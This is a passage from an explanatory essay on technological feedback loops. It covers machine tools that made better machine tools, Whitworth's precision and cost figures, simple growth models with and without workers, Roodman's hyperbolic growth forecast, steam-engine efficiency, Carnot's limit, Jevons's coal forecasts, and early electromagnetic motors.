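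| | Eliot, 1879 | a thousand years or so |
| Description | Disraeli, 1844 | already happening |
| | Marx, 1867 | already happening |

Only Etzler set a date that anyone then alive could have checked, and he was trying to attract investors. His failure does not show that nineteenth-century writers in general were overconfident. The others deserve no credit for good judgement on this point either, because their speculations could not yet have been proved wrong. Eliot's thousand years, taken literally, run until 2879, and the rest gave no date.

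Some writers assumed that nobody expected machines to surpass themselves. In 1891 the American author Wilford Hall argued that life needed a divine creator by analogy with machines, saying that no inventor builds a machine and expects it to evolve inventions more complex than itself. His argument depended on readers agreeing with this at once. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed about fifty years later that a machine could in principle produce something more complex than itself, so Hall had underestimated machines.

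The count of one could rise, because Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and acknowledge that they may have missed writers in other languages. Their account of evolving machines begins in the 1860s, and they added Etzler to their wider history only in the later *Afterword*, so obscure pamphlets may well contain other dated schemes. But they were looking for people who had written about self-reproducing machines, and dated forecasts are rare even in that group and were probably rarer among everyone else.

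## Machine tools that made better machine tools

When Marx described machines that build machines, engineers in London and Manchester had been using machines to improve machines for more than half a century. A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts metal to shape. Its own working parts are also made of cut metal, so an engineer can use an accurate machine tool to make a more accurate one.

Roe's *English and American Tool Builders* (1916) describes a machinist's equipment in 1775 as chiefly a hammer, a chisel and a file, with calipers and a wooden rule for measuring. James Watt spent ten years trying to build a full-sized steam engine, and complained that an 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch wider one way than the other. He packed the piston with cork, oiled rags and old hats, but steam still leaked past it. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a boring machine whose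 cutter bar ran right through the cylinder and was supported at the far end. Two years later Watt's partner Matthew Boulton wrote that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was nowhere out by more than the thickness of an old shilling, or about a twentieth of an inch. The new design had cut the error, relative to the cylinder's width, about twentyfold.

### How a copy can be better than the original

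A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutter. In a screw-cutting lathe, a long lead screw pushes the cutter sideways as the metal turns, so the cutter traces a spiral. The new screw has every fault of the lead screw, plus any the lathe adds, so a chain of such copies should get steadily worse. The London engineer Henry Maudslay (1771–1831) needed a way to make a good first screw and then improve on it.

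Before Maudslay, workmen cut most screws with file, chisel and hammer, and each nut fitted only its own bolt. *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age* (Cantrell and Cookson, 2002) reports that Maudslay tried every known method and had most success with a machine of about 1800 that did not need a screw to guide it. An angled knife bit into a turning bar of soft metal and left a spiral groove, which a second tool then deepened. Once he had a good soft screw, he could mount it in a lathe to cut others in harder metal.

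A lathe can cut a screw far more regular than its own lead screw when the lead screw moves the cutter through a long nut. If each thread of the lead screw is out of place by about a thousandth of an inch, randomly forward or back, a nut that grips one thread passes every error on to the cutter. A nut that bears evenly on 600 threads passes on only their average, and averaging reduces random errors by a factor of the square root of the number of threads, here about 24. The cutter then strays by about 1/24,000 of an inch.

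Averaging does not remove an error that all the threads share. If every thread is one part in a thousand too wide, the maker has to detect this by measuring the finished screw against a standard length, and correct it with gears between the work and the lead screw. Two pairs of gears, with 27 teeth to 25 and 37 to 40, give a ratio of exactly 0.999.

Maudslay made a screw five feet long with fifty threads to the inch, and a foot-long nut with 600 threads to fit it. He also built a bench micrometer that measured with a screw of a hundred threads to the inch, so a hundredth of a turn moved its jaws by a ten-thousandth of an inch. Workers in his shop called it the Lord Chancellor because it settled all disputes about size. Better screws made finer measurement possible, which exposed smaller faults in the next screw.

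A lathe also needs a flat bed, since the cutter cannot travel straighter than the surface that guides it. Engineers can produce flat surfaces without a flat reference by making three at once. A worker coats plate A with red ochre and oil, presses it against plate B, and scrapes B wherever the colour rubs off on it, until the two touch all over. They may still not be flat, because a shallow bowl fits a shallow dome. The worker then fits plate C to A the same way. If A is a bowl three thousandths of an inch deep, B and C are domes three thousandths high. Placed together, B and C touch only in the middle and leave a gap of six thousandths at the edge, twice the error in each plate. The worker scrapes both domes down, refits A, and repeats the process.

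In symbols, let a, b and c be the heights of the three surfaces above a perfect plane at matching points. Two surfaces fit if their heights cancel, so the three fits require

a + b = 0, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0

The first two give b = c, and the third then makes all three heights zero.

CircuitousRoot, a website on workshop history, warns that this familiar explanation is too simple. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* gives the exception. Suppose three square plates all have the same slight saddle shape, with one pair of opposite corners high and the other pair low. When one plate is folded over onto another, like closing a book, every high corner meets a low one. All three pairs therefore fit, even though none of the plates is flat. The equations don't account for the fact that folding a plate over swaps its left and right sides. Giving one plate a quarter turn before the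 test brings high corners against high corners and exposes the twist.

*The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper of 1912, still called work in triplicate the only way of originating a true plane. Any one of the three finished plates can serve as the reference for making more. James Nasmyth, Maudslay's former assistant, credited Maudslay with the method, but Cantrell and Cookson's book suggests that Joseph Whitworth, who began on the problem in Maudslay's workshop, soon reached a much higher standard. Whitworth presented his version to the British Association in 1840.

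In both methods a person supplied the judgement, by choosing the best screw, measuring its error or deciding where to scrape. According to CircuitousRoot, hand scraping has produced the finest machine slideways from the early nineteenth century to the present. The loop was therefore least closed at the step that raised accuracy.

### How fast the tools improved

Several of the engineers who took Maudslay's methods further had trained in his workshop. Richard Roberts worked there from 1814 to 1816, Whitworth around 1826 and Nasmyth from 1829. In 1817 Roberts built a planing machine, which cuts iron flat by passing a tool across it in straight strokes. Nasmyth developed a shaping machine and the steam hammer. Whitworth improved the planer and extended the uniform screws Maudslay had introduced in his own works to the whole trade. The Science Museum Group's *Whitworth's self-acting screw feed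 reversing tool box planing machine, 1842* records that engineers used such planers to make steam engines, spinning machinery and other machine tools.

According to Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, the precision of flat surfaces improved a hundredfold over these decades, from a thousandth of an inch for Maudslay's to a hundred-thousandth for Whitworth's.

| Date | Work or instrument | Error, or smallest difference it could show |
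|---|---|---|
| by 1774 | Watt's 18-inch cylinder | 3/8 inch |
| 1776 | Wilkinson's 50-inch cylinder | about 1/20 inch |
| by 1831 | Maudslay's flat surfaces | 1/1,000 inch |
| by 1831 | Maudslay's micrometer | 1/10,000 inch |
| from the 1830s | Whitworth's flat surfaces | 1/100,000 inch |
| 1850s | Whitworth's "millionth machine" | 1/1,000,000 inch |
| 1871 | Whitworth's workshop measuring machine | 1/40,000 inch |

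The table includes both manufactured objects and the instruments used to check them, so dividing the first figure by the smallest would exaggerate the gain in precision. Precision improved fiftyfold in the roughly 55 years between Wilkinson's cylinder and Maudslay's plates, doubling about every ten years, though even this compares a huge bore with a much smaller surface. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) makes the improvement look larger still by saying that a sixteenth of an inch counted as accurate before the machine that measured to a millionth of an inch. That may have been true for a workman using a rule, but Maudslay's micrometer could already measure far more finely.

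The millionth machine was also less useful than its name suggests. The Royal Society's *Millionth measuring machine* quotes an 1877 book that describes it as an instrument for comparing two lengths rather than for simple measurement. According to the Science Museum Group's *Whitworth's workshop length measuring machine*, it did not suit ordinary workshops, so Whitworth made a coarser model in 1871.

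The best-known cost figures are those Whitworth gave in 1856. *Joseph Whitworth by Samuel Smiles* reports him saying that thirty years earlier, the labour to make a cast-iron surface true by chipping and filing had cost 12 shillings a square foot, and that the planing machine now did it for less than a penny. Twelve shillings is 144 pence, so the labour cost had halved at least seven times, or about once every four years.

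This is a second-hand report, and Smiles seems to have muddled part of the speech. He has Whitworth explaining in detail how to make a true plane, but CircuitousRoot finds that the printed address only refers listeners to the 1840 paper. Whitworth also sold planing machines, and he left out the cost of the machine and the power to drive it. Above all, the figure compares hand work with machine work, and a trade can make that change only once. Whitworth's example of a finished product, a piece of cotton cloth for printing, fell less in price, from 30s. 6d. to 3s. 9d., or about eightfold, and cheaper raw cotton may account for some of that.

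According to Roe, most of the change in machine tools came between about 1800 and 1840, and the equipment of 1850 was much the same as that of his own day. The new methods took longer to spread. The navy's block-making machinery at Portsmouth was making interchangeable parts soon after 1800, but it had little influence on other British manufacturers, and in 1855 Britain had to import gun-making machinery from America. Cantrell and Cookson point out that mechanical knowledge advanced faster than anyone could publish it, so young workmen learned by moving from shop to shop. Their movement limited how quickly better tools could be used to make still better ones.

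In America, toolmakers carried skills between industries. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, started from evidence that new technology had raised American incomes far more than growth in capital and labour had. He argued that makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles sold different goods but all had to drill, mill and grind metal. A toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next, which Rosenberg called technological convergence. For example, Joseph R. Brown designed his universal milling machine of 1862 to cut the spiral grooves of drills for a musket factory, where workmen had been filing them by hand. Makers of sewing machines and other metal goods soon bought the machine too.

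### Growth in the British economy

The economy as a whole grew far more slowly than the best tools improved. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831, which would double it in 23 years. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later showed that such estimates gave too much weight to cotton and a few other fast-growing industries. Their revision of 1992 cut the rate to about 1.9 per cent, a doubling time of 37 years. In 2004 Crafts separated the growth that came from extra workers and equipment from the growth in productivity, meaning output per combined unit of both:

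| Period | Output growth a year | Doubling time | Productivity growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.6% | 116 years | 0.0% | none |
| 1780–1831 | 1.7% | 41 years | 0.3% | 231 years |
| 1831–1873 | 2.4% | 29 years | 0.75% | 93 years |

Much of the growth in output came from a larger population. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that output per head rose by about 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate that doubles it in 145 years. Over the thirty years that Whitworth described, the labour cost of a flat iron surface halved seven times, while national output roughly doubled.

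Part of the gap arises because precision work was only a share of what a machine cost. If truing surfaces made up a tenth of the cost of an engine, doing it for nothing would make the engine only a tenth cheaper. Further precision also often had no economic use. Making a steam cylinder a hundred times more accurate gains little if it already holds its steam, and Maudslay's five-foot screw, which he made for marking the scales of astronomical instruments, was far more accurate than any industrial workshop needed.

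### Machines with and without workers

Even if every machine had become much cheaper, the economy would still have needed people to run them. A small model shows how much this matters. Let output Y depend on the number of machines K and workers L:

Y = √(KL)

Start with 100 machines and 100 workers, who produce 100 units a year. Savers put 20 per cent of output into new machines, each of which costs one unit, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out every year:

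dK/dt = 0.2√(KL) − 0.05K

With the workforce fixed at 100, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. The second hundred machines raise output from 100 to 141, but going from 1,500 machines to 1,600 raises it only from 387 to 400. At 1,600 machines, 80 wear out each year and savings buy 80 new ones, so growth stops. Output after t years is 400 − 300e^(−t/40).

If machines can do everything the workers did, and each produces one unit a year by itself, the square root drops out of the formula and output is proportional to the number of machines. Each year the stock gains 20 per cent and loses 5 per cent, so it grows by 15 per cent, and output doubles every 4.6 years for as long as materials and power last.

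| Year | Output with 100 workers | Output with workforce growing 1% a year | Output with no workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 166 | 177 | 448 |
| 20 | 218 | 251 | 2,009 |
| 50 | 314 | 464 | 180,800 |
| 100 | 375 | 875 | 327 million |

All three economies save the same share of output. The economy in the middle column is closest to nineteenth-century Britain, and its growth eventually slows to 1 per cent, the rate at which its workforce grows.

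Better machine tools enter this model by making machines cheaper. If the price of a machine halves, the economy with 100 workers levels off at 800 instead of 400. That is a large gain, but it happens once, and further growth needs further price cuts. In the economy without workers, the same price cut raises the growth rate from 15 to 35 per cent a year, and output then doubles every two years. An identical improvement in machine tools therefore has a temporary effect on growth in one economy and a permanent effect in the other. (The square root is generous to machines. Economists usually give them a weight of about a third instead of a half, in which case halving their price raises the plateau by only 41 per cent.)

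In his report on American industry, quoted by Grace's Guide, Whitworth attributed the country's prosperity mainly to the condition of its labour market and an "eager resort to machinery". Machines there greatly reduced the need for scarce labour but did not eliminate it.

### The case for calling it an explosion

A doubling time of 29 years is slow compared with Whitworth's figures, but very fast by earlier historical standards. *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2017) describes growth before the industrial revolution as slow, intermittent and reversible. Output in England and the Netherlands roughly doubled between the late Middle Ages and about 1700. Mokyr compares what followed to a phase transition in physics, in which the whole system changed its behavior as well as its speed.

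Mokyr also argues that national accounts miss much of what new technology does for people. He cites William Nordhaus's finding that the usual statistics understated the fall in the price of artificial light. Nineteenth-century growth may therefore have been faster than the table suggests. But Mokyr thinks this error has been growing, and he is mainly concerned with recent digital goods and services. The error would have to be very large to bring British growth near the pace of the machine tools.

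In a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the economist David Roodman set industrial growth within a much longer history. His series for gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rises from 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BCE to 73.6 trillion in 2019, or about fifteen and a half doublings in twelve thousand years. The early doublings must have taken millennia, while the latest took 19 years.

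Roodman modelled this record as hyperbolic growth with random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions. When he ran the model forward from 2019, output became infinite at a median date of 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. He also found that industrial growth was fast even compared with the accelerating trend before it. Using only data up to 1700, he simulated many possible paths to 1820, and actual output in 1820 was around the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the simulations for each date used all the earlier data.

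The acceleration comes from technology. In the economist Robert Solow's standard model, output funds new equipment, but labour and technology grow at rates set outside the model, as the workforce does in the middle column above. Roodman let output fund all the inputs, including labour and technology. In his example, an economy begins with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, all four inputs double. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy can then invest four times as much in the next generation, which raises each input from two units to six and output to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

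The fit to history is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the early data are rough estimates. The figure for world output in 10,000 BCE is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of 400 dollars each, and most of the other values before 1800 also rest on population estimates. The researcher Ben Garfinkel objected in 2020 that numbers this rough cannot distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. Robin Hanson had already modelled the record in 2000 as a short series of exponential eras, each with its own doubling time. Such a model agrees better with Mokyr's phase transition, and it never predicts infinite output.

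Roodman's most striking graph also depends on its scale. He marks time by the number of years left before 2047, so the last ten years take up as much room as the ninety before them. On that scale the data fall close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. But he took 2047 from the fitted model, so the straight line isn't independent evidence for that date.

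The model's errors also come in runs. If it were right, the actual figures would scatter evenly above and below the middle of its simulations. Instead, they are above it three times in a row, for 1820, 1870 and 1913, and below it four times in a row since 1990. Roodman reports both runs and accepts that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The 16-year margin around 2047 assumes that the model has the right form, so it does not cover this kind of error.

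He does not expect infinite output either, since real innovations take time to spread, but he thinks another economic explosion is possible and that AI is the most likely route to one. When he added to the model a stock of natural resources that sunlight slowly renews and production uses up, the simulated economy took off a thousand years sooner, but then exhausted its resources and collapsed.

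## Steam engines and the coal that fed them

An economy that needed no workers would still need materials and power. Nineteenth-century Britain increasingly got its power from coal, and coal mining had a feedback loop. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines, so miners could follow the coal deeper. The coal fuelled more engines and smelted iron for engines, pumps and the railways that carried coal to new customers.

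In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), the French engineer Sadi Carnot ranked the revival of the coal mines as the steam engine's greatest benefit to England, ahead of its help to the iron trade. Flooding had threatened to close the mines, and he estimated that coal mining had grown tenfold since the engine arrived. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons described the rest of the loop, in which coal was used to make iron and railways carried the coal. Ironworks burned nearly a third of Britain's coal. Jevons quotes a French official's estimate that a ton of cast iron took about two and a half tons of coal, and a ton of wrought iron at least five. Coal was said to make up two thirds of the weight of all goods on English railways.

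Steam engines and coal formed a loop of machines feeding machines, but it grew slowly. Coal output rose by about 3.3 per cent a year between 1854 and 1863, a rate at which it would double in 22 years. The census counted 183,389 coal miners in 1851 and 246,613 in 1861, a rise of 3 per cent a year, so most of the extra coal came from extra miners. Engines pumped water and hauled coal, but men still cut the coal by hand. The loop supplied its own energy and iron but not its own labour, which kept its closure low.

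### Work per bushel of coal

Engineers rated a pumping engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot for each bushel of coal it burned. Thomas Newcomen's engine of about 1712 had a low duty because it wasted heat at every stroke. It filled a cylinder with steam, then condensed the steam with cold water, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston down into the vacuum. The cold water also chilled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to reheat. The New Atlantis' *The Most Useful Man Who Ever Lived* recounts how James Watt realized in 1765 that he could condense the steam in a separate vessel and keep the cylinder hot.

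The table combines figures from Jevons with two averages from William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). The percentages assume that coal holds 30 megajoules per kilogram. They also allow for the weight of the bushel, which was 84 pounds in the first two rows and about 94 in the next three. The 1859 figures probably refer to 112 pounds of coal, though Jevons put a question mark beside that weight.

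| Date | Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Average of 15 Newcomen engines at Newcastle | 5.6 | 0.7% |
| 1772 | John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine | 9.5 | 1.1% |
| 1793 | Average of 17 Watt engines in Cornwall | 19.6 | 2.1% |
| 1830 | Average Cornish engine | 43.4 | 4.6% |
| 1840 | Best engine in regular work, United Mines, Cornwall | 98 | 10.4% |
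| 1859 | Average Cornish engine | 54 | 4.8% |
| 1859 | Best Cornish engine | 80 | 7.1% |

Jevons also gave Watt's engines a duty of 26.6 million between 1779 and 1788, but they seem not to have achieved it. Grace's Guide quotes an early historian of the engines, a member of the Lean family, who could find no record of any engine reaching the 26 million that Watt had calculated. Pole put the average duty of Watt's engines at 17 to 20 million.

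An engine's duty, the work it did per unit of coal, affected how deep a mine could go. A pound of coal in the average engine of 1769 could lift a pound of water about 66,500 feet. If a mine had to raise ten pounds of water for every pound of coal it produced, that engine would burn 4.5 per cent of the mine's coal at a depth of 300 feet, 30 per cent at 2,000 feet and 60 per cent at 4,000 feet, leaving at most 40 per cent to sell. With the average Cornish engine of 1830, even the 4,000-foot mine would use less than 9 per cent of its coal on pumping.

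Cornish engineers made the largest gains by using steam at higher pressure and cutting off the supply early in each stroke, letting the steam already in the cylinder expand to finish it. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, explains why this happened in Cornwall. The county's tin and copper mines brought their coal by sea from Wales, so fuel was expensive. From 1811 the mine owners paid for a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed the duty and technical details of pumping engines at work in the county. Engineers could see which changes had succeeded and build on them. Owners often held shares in several mines, so they gained from any improvement in the district, and engineers gained a reputation when their engines did well.

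Cornish engineers also largely stopped patenting. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from about 6 per cent before 1813 to 0.9 per cent over the next forty years, while it was developing the most efficient engines in the country. When Arthur Woolf tried to charge mines for using his patented engine, most of them waited until the patent expired in 1818. He did not patent his improved valve of 1823. Nuvolari argues that open sharing speeds up progress when each advance builds on the last. Duty began to climb soon after the reports started, which fits this argument, but expensive coal and high-pressure steam also contributed, so the reports do not explain the whole rise.

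In Lancashire, where coal was cheap, mill owners kept to Watt's low-pressure design until at least the late 1840s. A typical engine there burned about 12 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, an efficiency of 1.6 per cent. The feedback loop delivered cheap coal, which removed the incentive to build better engines and so weakened one part of the loop.

Cornish progress slowed after about 1846. Average efficiency was hardly higher in 1859 than in 1830, and the best engine of 1859 fell short of the best of 1840 even if its bushel of coal weighed only 94 pounds. Jevons described some of the obstacles. Each enlargement of a boiler saved less fuel than the last, and hotter steam destroyed the lubricating oil and was said to attack the iron. These were limits of the Cornish design, and steam engines improved again later in the century, when steelmakers supplied stronger boilers, refiners produced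 oils that could stand the heat, and engineers let steam expand through several cylinders in turn. In 1884 Charles Parsons built a practical steam turbine, whose blades spin in the steam without rubbing against a cylinder, so the hottest parts need no oil.

### Carnot's ceiling

In 1824 Carnot asked whether the improvement of heat engines has an "assignable limit" that no invention could pass. He wrote that engineers were improving engines almost by chance, and that nobody knew whether air or some other vapour might work better than steam. He concluded that a limit exists and depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works.

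Carnot began by observing that an engine needs cold as well as heat, because nothing could condense the steam if everything around the engine were as hot as its furnace. He compared heat flowing from the furnace to the condenser with water falling over a mill wheel, where the temperature difference corresponds to the height of the fall. He then imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one.

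In the modern version of his argument, a reversible engine takes 100 units of heat from a furnace, turns 25 into work and passes 75 to the condenser. Suppose a better engine could turn 30 into work and pass on only 70. Of those 30 units of work, 25 could run the first engine backwards, so that it took 75 units of heat from the condenser and returned 100 to the furnace. The furnace would have lost no heat overall, and 5 units of work would be left over, all drawn from the condenser's heat. Such a pair of engines could power a ship by cooling the sea. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out, so the better engine cannot exist.

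Carnot treated heat as an indestructible fluid, caloric, which passes through the engine undiminished. The leftover work would therefore come from nothing, which he rejected as perpetual motion. Physicists abandoned the caloric theory around 1850, when they accepted that an engine turns some of its heat into work, but his conclusion needed only a small correction.

The size of the limit follows from an ideal engine that uses air. Measure temperature from absolute zero, by adding 273 to degrees Celsius, and let the furnace be at Th and the condenser at Tc. The engine repeats four steps:

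1. The air expands at temperature Th while it takes in heat Qh from the furnace.
2. With the cylinder insulated, the air expands further until it cools to Tc.
3. The piston compresses the air at Tc, and the air gives up heat Qc to the condenser.
4. With the cylinder insulated again, the piston compresses the air until it is back at Th and at its starting volume.

At a constant temperature, the heat that the air takes in or gives up is proportional to the temperature multiplied by the logarithm of the change in volume. If the volume changes by a factor of r, then

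Qh = nR Th ln r and Qc = nR Tc ln r

where n is the amount of air and R is a constant. The factor r is the same in both, because steps 2 and 4 run between the same two temperatures and so change the volume by the same proportion. Dividing gives Qc/Qh = Tc/Th. The work done is the heat taken in minus the heat given up, so the efficiency is

(Qh − Qc)/Qh = 1 − Tc/Th

This engine is reversible, and by Carnot's argument no other engine can be more efficient between the same temperatures. Carnot did not reach the formula himself. He said he did not know whether a fall from 100 to 50 degrees gave more or less power than a fall from 50 to zero.

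A Cornish boiler of the 1840s held steam at about 140°C, or 413 degrees above absolute zero, and its condenser was at about 30°C, or 303. Its ceiling was therefore 1 − 303/413, or 27 per cent. In a trial reported in 1845, an engine at the Fowey Consols mine achieved a duty of 125 million, which is 13 per cent of the coal's energy and half of the ceiling. A modern turbine with steam at 600°C and the same condenser has a ceiling of 1 − 303/873, or 65 per cent, and the best coal-fired power stations reach about 45 per cent. (The real ceiling is somewhat below 65 per cent, because the water takes in much of its heat before it gets to 600°C.)

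The formula separates two kinds of progress that the duty figures combine: moving closer to the maximum possible efficiency and raising that maximum. Newcomen's steam was at about 100°C, which allowed a maximum efficiency of 19 per cent, so an engine that achieved 0.7 per cent could be improved enormously without hotter steam. Watt mostly made improvements of the first kind. Cornish engineers made both kinds, raising the maximum by using steam at higher pressure and therefore higher temperature.

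Nuvolari reports that in 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer proposed a different limit from Carnot's. Palmer used the caloric theory to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The Cornish figures were already higher, so he concluded that they had to be wrong. Two years later the engine at United Mines was working at 98 million. Carnot had also used the mistaken caloric theory, but his argument rested on the impossibility of perpetual motion, a principle that remained valid after the theory was abandoned.

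A correct physical limit can mislead if people forget its conditions. Jevons quoted an estimate that a theoretically perfect steam engine, working between the usual temperatures, would burn 1.86 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, against about 4 pounds for an ordinary engine. A modern power station burns about 0.44 pounds for the same work. This is physically possible because its steam is far hotter than any that engineers of the 1860s could use.

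The ceiling also limits only the work each ton of coal can yield, not how many tons people burn or how many engines they build. The efficiency of the engine at Fowey Consols could at most have doubled, but British coal use had grown eightfold in the sixty years before Jevons wrote. World production has kept growing since. Mining Report's *News in Brief 2026* gives a record 9.1 billion tonnes for 2025, about a hundred times what Britain mined in 1863.

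### Why better engines burned more coal

Jevons argued that better engines increase coal use, while many of his contemporaries expected them to save coal. The coal an industry uses is the number of its works multiplied by the coal that each one burns. When a blast furnace needs less coal, iron gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and investors build more furnaces until total coal use rises. Jevons wrote of Thomas Savery's engine, the predecessor of Newcomen's, that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high", meaning that it burned too much coal to be worth using.

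Whether efficiency raises or lowers consumption depends on how strongly demand responds. Let E be the efficiency of engines, and suppose that fuel is the whole cost of power, so that doubling E halves the price. If demand for power then grows as E^h, the coal needed to supply it grows as

E^h / E = E^(h−1)

Jevons's rule, that more efficient engines increase total coal use, holds only when h, the price elasticity of demand for steam power, is greater than 1. Doubling the efficiency raises coal use by 41 per cent if h is 1.5, but lowers it by 29 per cent if h is 0.5.

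In the 1860s, it was plausible that more efficient steam engines would increase total coal use. Steam ploughs cost about as much to run as horses, and sailing ships still competed with steamers, so slightly cheaper steam power would open large new markets. Jevons made an exception for household fires, where he thought most of the coal saved would stay in the ground.

Jevons's best example is Scottish iron. Ironmasters cut the coal needed for each ton of iron to less than a third of what it had been, yet their total coal use rose tenfold, so they must have been making more than thirty times as much iron. The comparison exaggerates the effect of efficiency, because railways and a growing population would have raised demand for iron anyway. It does show that total coal use can rise greatly even when each ton of iron takes much less coal to make.

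### Jevons's forecast and British output

Jevons had reliable national coal figures for only ten years, 1854 to 1863. He compared two boom years, 1854 and 1861, and settled on a growth rate of 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate Britain would use about 100,000 million tons of coal between 1861 and 1970. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that 83,000 million tons lay within 4,000 feet of the surface, and the deepest mine then reached 2,500 feet.

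Jevons did not think that an exact figure for the reserves mattered much, and the arithmetic supports him. If consumption grew by 3.5 per cent a year, the reserves Hull estimated would last 104 years. With 50 per cent more coal, they would last only 12 years longer, and with twice as much, only 20 years longer, because consumption would double every 20 years.

Official returns allow a comparison with what miners actually produced:

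| Year | Projection at 3.5% growth (million tons) | Output (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 84 | 84 |
| 1871 | 118 | 117 |
| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1891 | 235 | 185 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
| 1913 | 500 | 287 |
| 1961 | 2,608 | about 190 |

Jevons's projection of British coal output was almost exact for a decade. Growth then slowed to about 2 per cent a year, output peaked in 1913 at little more than half the projected figure, and by 1961 it was less than a tenth of the projection. Two Royal Commissions treated the projection as a failed prophecy. A. W. Flux, who edited the third edition of *The Coal Question* in 1906, protested that they had misread it. Jevons had calculated the later figures to show that Britain could never reach them, and had written that a check to growth must become perceptible within a century. D. A. T. (1906), reviewing the new edition in *The Coal Question*, declared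 the prediction verified because growth had fallen from 3.63 per cent a year in the decade ending in 1860 to 2.17 per cent in the decade ending in 1900.

This defence is fair but proves little, because if 3.5 per cent growth would use up the accessible coal in 104 years, growth obviously had to slow within about a century. Jevons deserves more credit for a less famous remark. He thought it a "moderate supposition" that if growth stopped within half a century, consumption would by then be three or four times its level when he wrote. Output peaked 48 years after his first edition, at 3.3 times its 1863 level.

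Jevons was much less successful in explaining what would stop the growth. He expected deeper mining to make coal so expensive that British industry would lose its lead. But growth slowed within twenty years, long before coal ran short. Flux noticed that it had also slowed in neighbouring Continental countries since about 1865. He suggested that coal use had risen fastest while steam was first spreading through industry and transport, and that an economy already running on steam needed less rapid increases. If so, market saturation was the first thing to slow the growth.

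The decline in British coal production after 1913 owed more to falling demand than to geology. Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* accepts that geology affected the cost of coal but denies that it was the main reason production fell. It argues that Jevons failed to foresee both the large-scale use of petroleum and the economy's ability to use energy more efficiently when prices were high. The second point limits his own rule about efficiency, which he had drawn from a century of falling power costs.

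Britain has since almost stopped using coal. *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2025), from the government's energy digest DUKES, records output of 107,000 tonnes in 2024, the year the last coal-fired power station closed. Carbon Brief's *UK emissions fall 2.4% in 2025 as coal hits 400-year low* reports that demand fell below a million tonnes in 2025. But DUKES (2026) puts the coal left in current mining operations alone at 67 million tonnes, over six hundred years' supply at the 2024 rate of output.

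Carnot did not need to know about particular engines, because his argument covers every engine that runs on a difference in temperature, including turbines that nobody had yet imagined. To show that nothing could replace coal, Jevons had to examine the known alternatives one at a time, judging each by the machines of his day, so he could not rule out any he had not considered. He was right, however, that electricity carries power and does not create it, and that importing coal from America would have been ruinous at the freight rates of 1865.

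Etzler had thought natural power was so abundant that applying it would be easy. Jevons agreed that it was abundant, and calculated that the sun sends Britain about a thousand times as much energy each year as its mines supplied, but he considered wind too weak and irregular for industry. The Dowlais ironworks in Wales had engines of 7,308 horsepower, and he worked out that it would take a thousand large windmills to match them. A single large offshore turbine now exceeds that power in a good wind. *Britain's Energy Explained*, a review by the electricity system operator NESO, reports that wind was Great Britain's largest source of electricity in 2025. On 5 December that year, wind supplied a record 23,825 megawatts, about 4,400 times the power of the Dowlais engines. Calm weather is still a problem, as Jevons said it would be, and the grid covers it with gas, nuclear power, imports and storage.

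## Electromagnetic engines and the self-exciting dynamo

In the 1830s many inventors believed that battery-powered electric motors would soon replace steam, and a few thought the power might have no limit. By the time Jevons wrote in 1865 that electricity carries power and does not create it, inventors had learned this through hard experience.

A current in a coil of wire turns an iron core into a magnet, and reversing the current swaps the magnet's poles. Early motors, or "electromagnetic engines", used a rotating switch called a commutator to reverse the current at the right moments, so that the fixed magnets kept pulling the moving ones round. The current came from batteries, in which acid slowly dissolved zinc plates.

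### What the inventors expected

Thomas Davenport, a Vermont blacksmith, saw an electromagnet at an ironworks in 1833 and bought it instead of the iron he had come for. He told his neighbours that this power could move the largest boats, and by July 1834 he had built a rotating motor. In 1837 he and his partner Ransom Cook were selling shares in the invention. A friend of Davenport's set out their case in a pamphlet that year, *Electro-Magnetism. History of Davenport's Invention of the Application of Electro-Magnetism to Machinery*. The friend reported that the machine now produced 528 times as much power per pound as the first model. Since iron and electricity were both abundant, he saw no reason why "any amount of power necessary for human purposes" should be out of reach.

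The pamphlet reprints a report by Benjamin Silliman, a professor at Yale. Silliman first wrote that the power could increase indefinitely provided that the magnetism could. In his conclusions he dropped this condition, writing that people had "no knowledge of its limit" and might "therefore presume on an indefinite augmentation". But hardly anybody had yet looked for a limit. A Saratoga newspaper claimed that two of Davenport's models had put an unlimited increase almost beyond doubt, because a 5.5-inch wheel lifted 12 pounds and an 11-inch wheel lifted 88. If the larger model was twice the size in every direction, it held eight times as much metal but lifted only about seven times the weight.

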